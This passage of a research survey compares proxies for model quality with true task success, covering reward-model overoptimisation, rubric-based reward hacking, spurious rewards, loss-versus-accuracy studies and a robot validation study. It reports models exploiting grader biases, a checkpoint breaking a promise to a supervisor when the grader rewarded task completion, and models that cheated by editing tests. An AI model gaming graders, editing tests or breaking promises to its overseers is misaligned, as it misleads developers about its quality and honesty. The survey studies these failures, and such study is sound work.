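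The direct evidence is slight and mildly reassuring. Kwa and colleagues used two open reward models to score tens of thousands of texts, and the score distributions looked mostly light-tailed, with one ambiguous result for random text. They also searched for texts with extreme scores. A policy that produced the best of these 1 per cent of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 from the original model and gain less than 0.03 in average reward, far less than ordinary selection gains for a given divergence. But they measured only the tail of the score, and inferred from it that the error's tail is probably light too. Their reassuring theorems also require the error to be independent of the true value, which Kwa and colleagues do not expect to be the case in practice.

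Estimates of tail shape improve slowly with more sampling. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) describes the usual method, which fits a curve to the scores above a high threshold and estimates a shape number that is positive for heavy tails, zero for exponential ones and negative for bounded ones. With 10,000 scored outputs and a threshold at the top 1 per cent, the fit rests on 100 points. If the true shape is zero, the estimate will typically fall between −0.2 and 0.2, so it can't distinguish the three kinds of tail. Halving that range takes four times as many outputs. Learning the tail of the error, and not just of the score, would also require establishing the true value of every output in the sample.

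## Controlled experiments that train against a flawed grader

Researchers can know the true value of every output if they define it themselves. They choose two graders, treat the better one's scores as the truth, and train a model only on the worse one's scores. The better grader scores the same outputs, but its scores are not used in training. Plotting both sets of scores against the amount of training shows whether and when they diverge.

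Divergence is easy to observe in these experiments because an automatic grader can score thousands of answers at every checkpoint. Researchers can also rerun the experiment with a larger model or a different flaw. But the better grader is usually another language model with its own flaws, so the experiment measures how far two automatic graders diverge. The flawed grader's scores might have diverged from human judgement sooner, later or not at all.

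### A model in place of human judges

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, set the pattern for later experiments of this kind. They used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) in place of human judges. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of the gold model's comparisons, then optimised a language model against each proxy in two ways. *Best-of-n* selection generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, while reinforcement learning changes the language model itself.

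They measured how far optimisation had moved the model by its KL divergence from the starting model, and worked with the square root of that distance, d. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 for a thousand answers and 10.0 for 60,000. If R is the improvement in the gold score, in standard deviations, these curves fitted the results:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

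Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes the early gain and β describes how quickly it wears off. Both must be fitted separately for each method, and they depend on the proxy's size and training data.

The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/2β. For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25, which corresponds to choosing from about 1,400 answers. The gold score improves by 1.25 at that point. Choosing from 60,000 answers, about 43 times as many, raises d to 3.16 and reduces the improvement to 1.16. The reinforcement learning curve peaks where log d = α/β − 1 and falls more gradually afterwards.

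Gao and colleagues chose the parabola when they had tried at most a thousand answers, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000, which is stronger evidence than a good fit alone. They chose the other curve after trying several forms, and it can't be right close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

The gold score would have kept rising if the proxies' errors had been just independent, normally distributed noise, so its fall also rules that out.

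Gao and colleagues also found that proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance, and that larger proxies generally led to higher gold scores. Penalising KL divergence had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, although they warn that this may depend on their training settings. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

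Distance is a poor way to compare methods, however, because reinforcement learning moved the model much further than best-of-n for the same change in gold score. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

### Removing the separate reward model

Some training methods use human preferences without a separate reward model. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) takes pairs of answers and raises the model's probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both changes from the starting model. The preference data still define a reward implicitly, and the model can learn the wrong behaviour directly from them.

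In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, to train models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They set seven different limits on how far a model could move from its starting point. GPT-4 judged whether each summary was better than one from the dataset. As the limit loosened, the share of summaries judged better rose and then fell. Under loose limits, the models often did best after a quarter of the training data and got worse from there.

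Gao's curve for reinforcement learning fitted these results surprisingly well, but a parabola in d fitted about equally well, so the results support a rise followed by a decline but not a specific curve. The largest model showed little or no decline under IPO. Length is an obvious thing for such a model to exploit, but correcting for it didn't prevent the decline in DPO and may have made it worse.

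### Adding a bias on purpose

In both studies the proxy had whatever flaws it happened to pick up, which makes it hard to say what the model exploited. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built an environment called CHERRL in which they chose the flaw themselves. A judge scores each answer against a *rubric*, a written list of what a good answer should do. A second judge looks only for one irrelevant feature and awards a bonus of 1 if it finds it:

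training reward = clean score + 0.5 × bonus

Both judges are the same language model, Qwen3.5-27B. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small model from the same family, on instruction-following tasks and health questions, with four possible biases: particular words, a tone with friendly or blessing phrases, a fixed layout, and praise for the answer itself. In one run, the model learned to fill its answers with the word "empower".

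They dated the onset by combining two signals. The first is the gap between the training reward and the clean score, averaged over the answers at each step. The bonus is the only difference between the two, so a gap of 0.10 means that about one answer in five receives it. The second is the share of the highest-scoring answers that contain the feature, as detected by simple text-matching rules. They averaged each signal over five steps and found the first step at which both had reached their thresholds. They repeated this with 12 pairs of thresholds, from 0.08 to 0.12 for the gap and from 15 to 30 per cent for the share. They took the most frequent result as the onset and the earliest and latest results as its range.

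Six of the eight settings diverged:

| Tasks | Rewarded feature | Onset (training step) | Range | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Words | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| Instructions | Layout | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |
| Instructions | Tone | None | – | – |
| Health | Tone | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| Health | Words | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
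| Health | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| Health | Layout | None | – | – |

In these six runs, the training reward kept rising while the clean score levelled off or fell. The onset rule dates the spread of the shortcut rather than the change in the clean score alone, so the harm may begin at a different step. In the other two settings, the rewarded behaviour was rare for that kind of task. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model didn't come across it often enough, and might have done so in a longer run.

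### Why some shortcuts appear early

The odds ratio in the table is the odds that a good answer contains a feature divided by the odds that a bad answer does, using answers from the first 60 steps, before any onset. A ratio above 1 means the feature is more common in good answers. For example, if one in eleven good answers contains self-praise (odds of 1 to 10) and one in six bad answers does (odds of 1 to 5), the odds ratio is 0.5.

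Wang and colleagues argue that a high ratio makes the onset earlier. If good answers already tend to contain the rewarded words, training for good answers makes those words more frequent, and the model soon receives the bonus regularly. Self-praise was more common in bad answers, so ordinary training discouraged it at first.

Within each set of tasks, the three onsets come in the order this explanation predicts. That would happen by chance in both sets about once in 36 times, so the evidence is suggestive but thin. Some additional runs fit less well. Those runs repeated the layout setting on instructions and the word setting on health questions, with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0. At each bonus, layout had the higher odds ratio but appeared more than 180 steps later. Since the two settings use different tasks, the explanation may still hold within one kind of task, but an odds ratio alone doesn't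 predict when onset occurs.

After onset, a shortcut seems to spread more slowly if it is harder for the model to produce. The share of answers with the shortcut rose by at least 40 per cent within 100 steps in every diverging run except the one with the layout bias. When Wang and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B directly for each feature, it produced the layout in 66 per cent of attempts and each of the others in at least 95 per cent. Changing the size of the bonus barely affected how quickly the layout spread.

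### The damage one benchmark missed

Wang and colleagues also tested the trained models on separate benchmarks: IFBench, which measures instruction following, and Arena-Hard, a general benchmark in which a language model compares answers.

| Training on instructions | IFBench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7 | 10.3 |
| Clean score only | 33.3 | 8.5 |
| Bonus for words | 27.3 | 9.5 |
| Bonus for layout | 27.3 | 7.0 |
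| Bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 10.5 |

The model that learned to praise itself scored 8 points lower on IFBench than the untrained model. On Arena-Hard it scored slightly above the untrained model and 2 points above the one trained on the clean score. A team that looked only at Arena-Hard would have picked the most damaged model of the five. Wang and colleagues suggest that the language model that judges Arena-Hard may give higher scores to this model's style, but they didn't test this.

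The health results were milder. Clean training raised the score on a health benchmark from 42.8 to 47.4. The models with a bonus for words or tone reached 44.4 and 43.2, losing most of that gain but still improving on their starting point. Only the model with a bonus for self-praise fell below the starting point, to 36.1. It also scored lower on Arena-Hard, at 8.5 compared with 10.6 for clean training, while the other two scored about the same as the cleanly trained model.

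These separate benchmarks matter because the clean judge is free of the added bonus but not neutral. Two of the authors checked a sample of its scores from 24 training steps and differed from it by 0.095 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. That agreement is fairly close, but it doesn't show whether the clean judge also overrates answers that praise themselves. Divergence is also easier to measure in CHERRL because each run has one large bias whose form the researchers know. They used the onsets to test an automatic detector, but whether the detector works is a separate question from whether the divergence occurs.

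### Changing the model, the selection or the prompt

Does it matter how a developer optimises the proxy? *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, a paper by Vansh Wahi from September 2026, compares three ways: training the model's *weights* (its parameters), selecting among its outputs, and revising the instructions in its prompt. Wahi ran no new experiments with language models. His comparison is an exact calculation for an imaginary model with only five possible outputs:

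| Output | Starting probability | True value | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Proxy A overrates two outputs that the model rarely produces. The average true value starts at 0.31. Training, which in this calculation can shift probability freely among the outputs, first raises the average to 0.67, but it falls to 0.40 under the strongest optimisation considered. Best-of-n raises it to 0.68, then lowers it towards 0.10, because a large enough sample nearly always contains output e. The imaginary prompt can only shift probabilities in one fixed pattern and by a limited amount. With it, the average ends at 0.60, the highest final value of the three methods.

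Proxy B's error is on output a, which the model already produces half the time. Training and selection now lower the true value from the start, and the prompt lowers it to 0.04. Limited reach helped only when the error was on a rare output. The paper gives no general ranking of the three methods because the result depends on which errors a method can reach and how easily it finds them.

It is unknown how closely real prompts behave like the imaginary one, but they can go wrong. Wahi cites a production system in which a revised prompt raised the share of explanations a judge accepted from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent. The new prompt used the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system's precision at identifying defects hadn't changed.

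### Learning what the grader wants

A model that writes "empower" in every answer may have learned only that habit, or it may have learned more generally to work out what its grader rewards and do that. The general tendency would be harder to repair, because fixing one flaw in the grader would leave it in place.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, July 2026), a study by the safety organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI, looked for this tendency in four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. The researchers trained copies of each checkpoint on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that OpenAI's grader rewards one style of code while users prefer the opposite style, and another learned the reverse. If both copies write in the style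 the grader supposedly rewards, the difference between their code shows how much the grader influences the model.

The researchers could have put the same information in a prompt, but a capable model may recognise such a prompt as a test and give the answer it thinks the testers want. The styles were trivial, such as single or double quotation marks, so neither was better for the task.

Across 14 coding evaluations, the grader's influence grew on average between the earliest and latest checkpoints, whether the documents set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, European Union law. The results changed much less in comparisons without the grader, such as users against leadership, which makes it less likely that later checkpoints were simply better at absorbing the documents. The growth was clear on two of the four main evaluations, but results were mixed on the other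 two.

In another test, on honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and then could finish its coding task only by breaking the promise. The documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leadership that wanted honesty, or the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
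|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

When the documents described a grader that rewarded honesty, the late checkpoint kept its promise more often than the early one, so it wasn't simply more dishonest. A developer who tested it under such a grader would have got a reassuring result that was weak evidence of how it behaved elsewhere. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, gave a similar pattern.

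Højmark and colleagues also applied the method to two models that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until they cheated by editing the tests. On one choice of coding style, the grader's average influence rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5. Because the documents contained nothing about editing tests, the increase suggests that training on one exploit can strengthen a broader tendency to follow the grader.

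When Højmark and colleagues deliberately trained a model to please users, it still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four evaluations. They attribute this to weak training of that model. Differences between the sets of documents could also distort how strong the grader's influence appears at any one checkpoint, but they can't easily explain why that influence grows across checkpoints that all get the same documents. The growth is therefore the stronger finding, though it comes from one training run, mostly on short programming tasks, and other runs may differ.

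### When random rewards raise the score

Training on a flawed grader can harm a model, but Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Spurious Rewards* that training on a useless one sometimes helps. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with five different rewards and tested it on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 problems. Before training, it answered 49.4 per cent of them correctly.

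| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 points |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 points |
| A particular incorrect answer | 24.1 points |
| A coin flip | 21.4 points |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 points |

The coin flip is the hardest case, because it contains no information about the answer. The average reward stays at one half whatever the model does, yet the reference measure improves. This differs from cases where the proxy improves while the target declines.

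The effect depended heavily on the model. Rewards unrelated to correctness nearly always failed to improve Llama and OLMo models, and sometimes made them worse. Shao and colleagues therefore looked for something Qwen2.5-Math already did well before the extra training. The model wrote Python code as part of its reasoning in 65 per cent of its answers, although it could not run the code. It got 61 per cent of those answers right, against 28 per cent of the others. After training with random rewards, more than 90 per cent of its answers contained code. Forcing the model to begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points without the extra training.

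Shao and colleagues argue that random rewards strengthen a model's existing habits because of *clipping*, which limits the proportion by which each word's probability can change. The training method compares several answers to the same question and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. With random rewards, these changes would cancel out on average without clipping. But if the limit is 20 per cent, a word's probability can rise from 0.5 to 0.6, but only from 0.01 to 0.012, which favours what the model already tends to do. When the researchers removed clipping, random rewards no longer improved performance reliably, and it rose or fell by chance across repeated runs. The first version of *Spurious Rewards* left the full mechanism open, while a later version gives clipping as the explanation.

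In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected a simpler explanation, that the model had already seen the test. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem. It completed the rest word for word for 54.6 per cent of the problems and answered 53.6 per cent correctly. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8 and 2.4 per cent. On a newer benchmark, Qwen's rate of exact completion fell to zero.

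Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that couldn't have been in the training data. Correct rewards improved the model steadily, random rewards made training unstable without reliable gains, and rewarding wrong answers quickly made the model worse. This is good evidence that memorization contributed to the MATH-500 result. They also found that much of the apparent gain came from a low starting score, because the official prompt format made the untrained model perform badly and training partly overcame that handicap.

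In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) calculated that clipping supplies too weak a signal to improve answers directly. They argued that it instead makes the model's outputs less varied, which may or may not help. They also reported gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, and concluded that memorised test questions can't fully explain the gains. But they too relied mainly on MATH-500, and QwQ comes from the same developers as Qwen, so their conclusion depends mostly on the Llama results. They cited contrary experiments by Oertell and colleagues (2025), who found no consistent improvement from random rewards and attributed the reported gains to details of the training method and evaluation.

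*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also examines the role of memory, and reports that the model switches from reasoning to recall at particular layers. However, its tests count a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. That comes close to assuming the conclusion, since the model might also have improved on those questions by reasoning better or using a better format.

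The dispute over the mechanism is unresolved, but correct rewards improved scores on new problems clearly more than the other rewards did. Shao and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, whose questions postdate the models' training data, and found that the other rewards changed its score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

A higher benchmark score doesn't establish that a new reward was informative. Shao and colleagues retested two published training methods that need few or no correct answers. Both worked well on Qwen models but often gave no gain on others. A comparison run with random rewards needs no correct answers, and it shows how much of the improvement would have happened without an informative reward.

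## Comparisons of loss with task success across models and checkpoints

Loss is one of the most common proxies developers use to choose between models they already have. To find out whether the model or checkpoint with the lowest loss also does the task best, researchers usually measure the loss and task success of many models and check whether the two correlate.

### What the loss averages

Language models read text as *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. If a text has n tokens and the model gave the i-th token a probability of pᵢ, the *cross-entropy loss* is

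L = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n

*Perplexity* is the exponential of the loss, exp(L). *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (2026) describes it as a standard metric for language models. A loss of 2.3 gives a perplexity of about 10, the same as if the model always spread its probability evenly over ten tokens. Loss and perplexity rank models in the same order on any given text. Researchers normally calculate both on *validation* text, which they keep out of training.

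Suppose two models each predict a correct 200-token answer to an arithmetic question, and one token is the final number:

| | Loss on each of the other 199 tokens | Probability of the correct number | Loss on that number | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.50 | 95% | 0.05 | 0.498 |
| Model B | 0.48 | 10% | 2.30 | 0.489 |

Model B has the lower average loss but usually gets the number wrong. Its small advantage on the other tokens adds up to 3.98, which outweighs its disadvantage of 2.25 on the number. B would still have the lower average loss as long as it gave the correct number a probability above 1.8 per cent.

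*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for a large class of language models, any model that can confidently copy strings of zeros of any length will copy some other long strings wrongly with almost the same loss. For example, it may copy a string of zeros that ends in a single 1 as all zeros. One different symbol among thousands barely changes the model's probabilities, so its output stays the same, and the loss from the one mistake is averaged over the whole string. The proof assumes that the model always outputs its most probable token. Tests on a small model and on Google's Gemma 3 4B matched the prediction, although Gemma's results were noisier.

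The loss also depends on confidence, as in the earlier example of sorting spam. Veličković and colleagues worked out how much accuracy a model needs on yes-or-no questions to justify more confidence. If it always answers with confidence c and is right a fraction a of the time, its loss is

L = −a log c − (1 − a) log(1 − c)

A model that is right 80 per cent of the time with a confidence of 60 per cent has a loss of 0.59. If its confidence rises to 99 per cent, its loss falls only if it is right more than 87 per cent of the time. At 85 per cent accuracy its loss is 0.70, so a developer who chose by loss would reject the more accurate model.

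How well loss tracks accuracy seems to depend on how closely the test resembles the training data. In one experiment, a model was trained to detect whether a string of up to 16 bits contains an odd number of ones, and a checkpoint was saved every 100 steps. On new strings of that length, loss and accuracy had a correlation of −0.94, so checkpoints with lower loss were usually more accurate. On strings of 128 bits, the correlation was positive, and the most accurate checkpoint had one of the highest losses.

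Some researchers also calculate the perplexity of text that a model has written, which measures how predictable the text is but not whether it is true. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) compares ordinary fine-tuning with fine-tuning that adds noise to protect the privacy of the training data. The privately trained models often wrote text with lower perplexity, but the ordinary model's text was more factually accurate.

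### One curve for many models

There is fairly good evidence that loss tracks ability among models trained on the same text. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) trained models with 14 to 600 million parameters on documents from one collection. Some models trained on each document once, some trained on the same documents many times, and others also trained on paraphrases. When average accuracy on five benchmarks was plotted against validation loss, all the runs fell on one curve, so models with the same loss had about the same accuracy however they had reached it.

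Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, used more than 6,000 checkpoints to find out what determines such a curve. They measured the loss on ordinary validation text and on the correct answers to benchmark questions, and found that this formula fitted well:

L(benchmark) ≈ K × (L(validation) − E₁)^κ + E₂

E₁ and E₂ are the lowest losses the training data allow on each kind of text, and K and κ are fitted numbers. Changing the training text moved the curve a lot, but changing the model's size, the length of text it could read at once or the training settings hardly moved it. Even replacing Llama with Mamba, which has a very different internal design, made little difference.

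Their results for models with about 420 million parameters show both effects. Each figure is an average over five validation texts or five benchmarks:

| Training text | Mamba, validation loss | Mamba, benchmark loss | Llama, validation loss | Llama, benchmark loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 3.63 | 3.88 | 3.58 | 4.04 |
| C4 | 3.61 | 4.75 | 3.58 | 4.78 |
| The Pile | 3.41 | 4.70 | 3.41 | 4.68 |

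The two designs give similar results when they share training text. But a developer who chose the training text by average validation loss would pick the Pile, even though FineWeb-Edu leads to a much lower benchmark loss. Validation loss doesn't distinguish C4 from FineWeb-Edu. The size of the difference in benchmark loss depends on the choice of benchmarks, however. MMLU alone accounts for about two thirds of Mamba's gap between FineWeb-Edu and C4.

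These benchmark figures are still losses, and a model can lower its loss on the correct answers without getting more questions right. On a multiple-choice question, for example, the probability it gives the right option may rise from 1 to 2 per cent while the probability it gives a wrong one rises from 3 to 6. Its loss on the right option falls from 4.6 to 3.9, but it still picks the wrong one. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found a similar case in their Mamba model, which never did better than chance on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, although its loss there followed the curve as well as it did elsewhere.

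Qin and colleagues had the same problem with harder benchmarks such as school mathematics and programming, where models this small hardly beat chance. They also switched from accuracy to the loss on the correct answer on these benchmarks, so only their accuracy results directly support the claim that loss predicts ability.

### Why only 39 per cent of tasks scaled predictably

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed published results on 46 tasks. On 18 of them (39 per cent), performance followed a simple enough curve in the loss that researchers could predict a large model's score from those of small ones. On the other 28, performance got worse as the loss fell, changed direction, jumped suddenly, or was too noisy or too flat to show a useful trend.

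The choice of validation text could also reverse a comparison. When Lourie and colleagues measured loss on C4 text, models trained on the RedPajama collection scored higher on CoQA, a benchmark of questions asked in conversation, than models trained on C4 with the same loss. When they measured loss on computer code instead, the C4 models scored higher at the same loss. One likely reason is that a model trained on little code has a high loss on code without being any worse at conversation, so it scores higher on CoQA than other models with the same loss.

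Some irregular results came from details of the experiment. Scores on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in one group of models but improved smoothly in another, whose developers used a different number of answer options. On BoolQ, one group showed no trend because its models had similar losses. The 39 per cent figure therefore describes one set of experiments and doesn't show that loss is unrelated to ability on the other 61 per cent of tasks.

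The result from Lourie and colleagues also conflicts less than it seems to with the single curve that Qin and colleagues found. Qin and colleagues asked whether different training runs share a curve, while Lourie and colleagues asked whether the curve has a simple shape. If every model scored at chance until its loss reached 2.5 and then improved suddenly, models with equal losses would have the same score, but nobody could predict the improvement from the weaker models. Averaging over five benchmarks also hides irregularities that are obvious in 46 separate tasks.

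A later paper with the same lead author is more optimistic about loss. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue that loss fully captures a model's abilities as long as the training data stay the same, and that changing the data breaks the link. They rely mainly on results from Mayilvahanan and colleagues. They also compared two versions of the Transformer, the standard design for language models, on several tasks that small models can partly do, and found that both followed the same trend.

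"Fully" is too strong if the developer intends to train the model further. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, varied *weight decay*, a setting that shrinks the model's parameters slightly at every training step. A common default is 0.1. One group of models had a billion parameters and the same training data, and each then received further training on six sets of reasoning problems:

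| Weight decay | Validation loss before further training | Reasoning after further training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.6088 | Worst of the three |
| 0.3 | 2.6208 | Best of the three |
| 1.0 | 2.7064 | Better than with 0.1 |

Choosing by loss would select the worst starting point. Han and colleagues suggest that stronger weight decay leaves the model less closely fitted to its original data and easier to adapt, but they haven't established the mechanism. Models with lower loss still tended to perform better after further training, though no group contained more than ten models.

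Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that weight decay made no difference to their curves. But they compared only two values, 0.1 and 0.033, and tested the models without training them further, so the two results are compatible.

These studies suggest that loss is a good guide to task success when the models were trained on the same data, their losses are measured on the same text and differ by more than noise, and the developer doesn't intend to train the chosen model any further. But developers often want a proxy to help them decide which data to train on, and in that case the models they compare have been trained on different data.

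### Choosing a model for reinforcement learning

Many developers train reasoning models in two further stages. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model learns to imitate worked solutions. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for reaching correct answers. The second stage is expensive, so developers usually run it on whichever fine-tuned model has the best benchmark score.

Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, tested this practice on hundreds of models, using seven mathematics benchmarks and more than a million GPU hours. For Llama3-8B, the score after fine-tuning explained only 43 per cent of the variation in the score after reinforcement learning. Mistral-NeMo-12B kept improving during fine-tuning for up to four passes over the same examples, but its score after reinforcement learning stopped improving after two. Fine-tuning raised Qwen3-4B's score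 substantially, but the model then did worse after reinforcement learning than it did with reinforcement learning alone.

The content of the examples also mattered. Fine-tuning on the shortest solutions raised scores faster than fine-tuning on a random selection, but led to lower final scores. Kang and colleagues think short solutions are easier to learn because they resemble what the model already writes, but that they teach it less of the reasoning it needs later.

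Reinforcement learning can reward a correct solution only if the model sometimes produces one. This suggests using *Pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model makes n attempts at a problem and c of them are correct, the estimate is

Pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. Suppose one model always solves half of the problems and never solves the others. Its Pass@1 and its Pass@64 are both 50 per cent. Another model has a 40 per cent chance on every problem, so its Pass@1 is lower but its Pass@64 is almost 100 per cent. Reinforcement learning has something to reward on every problem for the second model, and on only half of them for the first.

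Kang and colleagues also proposed the loss on held-out worked solutions. As a model goes over the same examples again and again, it overfits, and this loss starts to rise even while the benchmark score is still improving. The table gives the rank correlation between the predicted and actual final scores, where 1 means that the prediction put all the models in the right order:

| Predictor | Llama, same data source | Mistral, same data source | Llama, different datasets | Mistral, different datasets |
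|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Held-out loss | 0.94 | 0.90 | – | – |
| Pass@64 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

Here the loss was a better proxy than the benchmark score. But Kang and colleagues reported no loss results for comparisons across datasets, because each dataset had its own held-out examples and the losses could not be compared fairly. Changing the data again makes the loss unusable.

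Ranking the models was easier than predicting their scores. For Mistral models trained on the same data source, Pass@64 explained 57 per cent of the variation in final scores and held-out loss explained 79 per cent. These tests covered only mathematics and one reinforcement learning method, and they left out Qwen, whose final scores hardly varied. Pass@64 also takes a lot of compute, since it requires at least 64 answers to every question. Kang and colleagues generated 256 per question.

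Two other papers support the view that a model's score after fine-tuning is incomplete evidence of how well it will do after reinforcement learning. In *PriFT* (2026), a fine-tuning method called DFT produced a stronger model than the standard method, but that model gained less from reinforcement learning. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) describes four checkpoints from one fine-tuning run. Reinforcement learning became much more effective once the fine-tuning loss had fallen to about 0.16, although the model's scores before reinforcement learning had improved only moderately. It worked best at a loss of about 0.05. More fine-tuning helped in that case, so stopping early is not always better.

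### The robot arm that didn't start

Each trial on a real robot takes minutes of a person's time, which makes a quick proxy especially attractive. Many robots learn by imitation. A person steers the arm through the task, and the policy learns to predict the person's next movements from camera images and joint positions. Developers can then test its predictions on demonstrations held out of training.

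Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, compared validation loss with the results of 930 real-robot trials of 82 checkpoints. The task was to pick up a green ball lying near two red ones and drop it in a basket. Cowling recorded 225 demonstrations, kept 25 for validation, and trained four kinds of policy (ACT, Diffusion Policy, SmolVLA and π0.5) on 12 to 200 of the rest. Their losses measure different things, so Cowling also calculated the *action error*, the average difference between the joint positions the policy chose and those the demonstrator chose.

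Within each kind of policy, lower action error went with more success. A rank correlation of −1 would mean that the order was perfect:

| Policy | Checkpoints | Error and success | Expected from the amount of data alone | Error and success with the amount of data held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 20 | −0.88 | −0.89 | +0.28 |
| SmolVLA | 20 | −0.68 | −0.62 | −0.08 |
| π0.5 | 15 | −0.55 | −0.50 | −0.22 |
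| Diffusion Policy, trimmed demonstrations | 10 | −0.48 | −0.48 | +0.11 |
| Diffusion Policy, full demonstrations | 10 | −0.23 | −0.34 | −0.16 |

For the fourth column, Cowling simulated trials in which a checkpoint's chance of success depended only on the number of demonstrations it had learned from. The real correlations were no stronger than the simulated ones. The action error gave no information about success beyond what the number of demonstrations already provided.

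None of the correlations in the last column differs clearly from zero. This is weak evidence on its own, because most checkpoints had only ten trials and policies trained on the same demonstrations had similar errors. But some policies with similar errors behaved very differently. Cowling trained SmolVLA four times on the same 200 demonstrations, changing only the random seed. The four versions started to move in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of their ten trials, although their action errors differed by only about 1 per cent.

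Error was a worse guide to success when comparing different kinds of policy. With 200 demonstrations, the rank correlation between error and success was +0.90, so policies with lower error generally did worse. Diffusion Policy trained on full demonstrations had the lowest error but succeeded in 3 of 110 trials.

Part of this reversal comes from the way Cowling calculated the error. Predictions get worse further into the future, and the calculation covered 100 steps for ACT but only 24 for Diffusion Policy. The ranking also includes only five policies. Comparing SmolVLA with π0.5 is fairer, because the calculation covered 50 steps for both. Their errors were almost equal, at 4.98 and 5.11, but SmolVLA succeeded 38 per cent of the time and π0.5 73 per cent.

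Nearly all of that difference came from trials in which the arm never left its resting position. This happened in 47 per cent of SmolVLA's trials and 96 per cent of Diffusion Policy's trials with full demonstrations, but never with ACT or π0.5. When SmolVLA did move the arm, it succeeded 71 per cent of the time, about as often as π0.5. In those trials, action error predicted success well, with a rank correlation of −0.81.

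Held-out demonstrations can't reveal this failure, because the demonstrator always moved. The closest case is the short pause before the demonstrator begins, when the correct prediction is to stay still, so a policy that never moves gets a perfect score there. Cowling could not have solved this by holding out more demonstrations of the same kind.

Cowling then cut the pauses from the demonstrations and retrained Diffusion Policy. Successes rose from 2 in 40 trials to 34 in 70. The action error got slightly worse, although the two figures aren't strictly comparable because Cowling had also cut the pauses from the validation demonstrations. The lighting also contributed to the failure, because Cowling ran the trials in dimmer light than the demonstrations. In brighter light, Diffusion Policy trained on the uncut demonstrations started in 16 of 50 trials instead of 2. Validation data recorded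 under the same conditions as the training data wouldn't reveal the effect of lighting either.

These results all come from one task and one robot arm, so the exact correlations may not hold elsewhere. But the problem with the pauses could affect any policy that developers check only against recordings of people doing the task.

### Stopping when the loss is lowest

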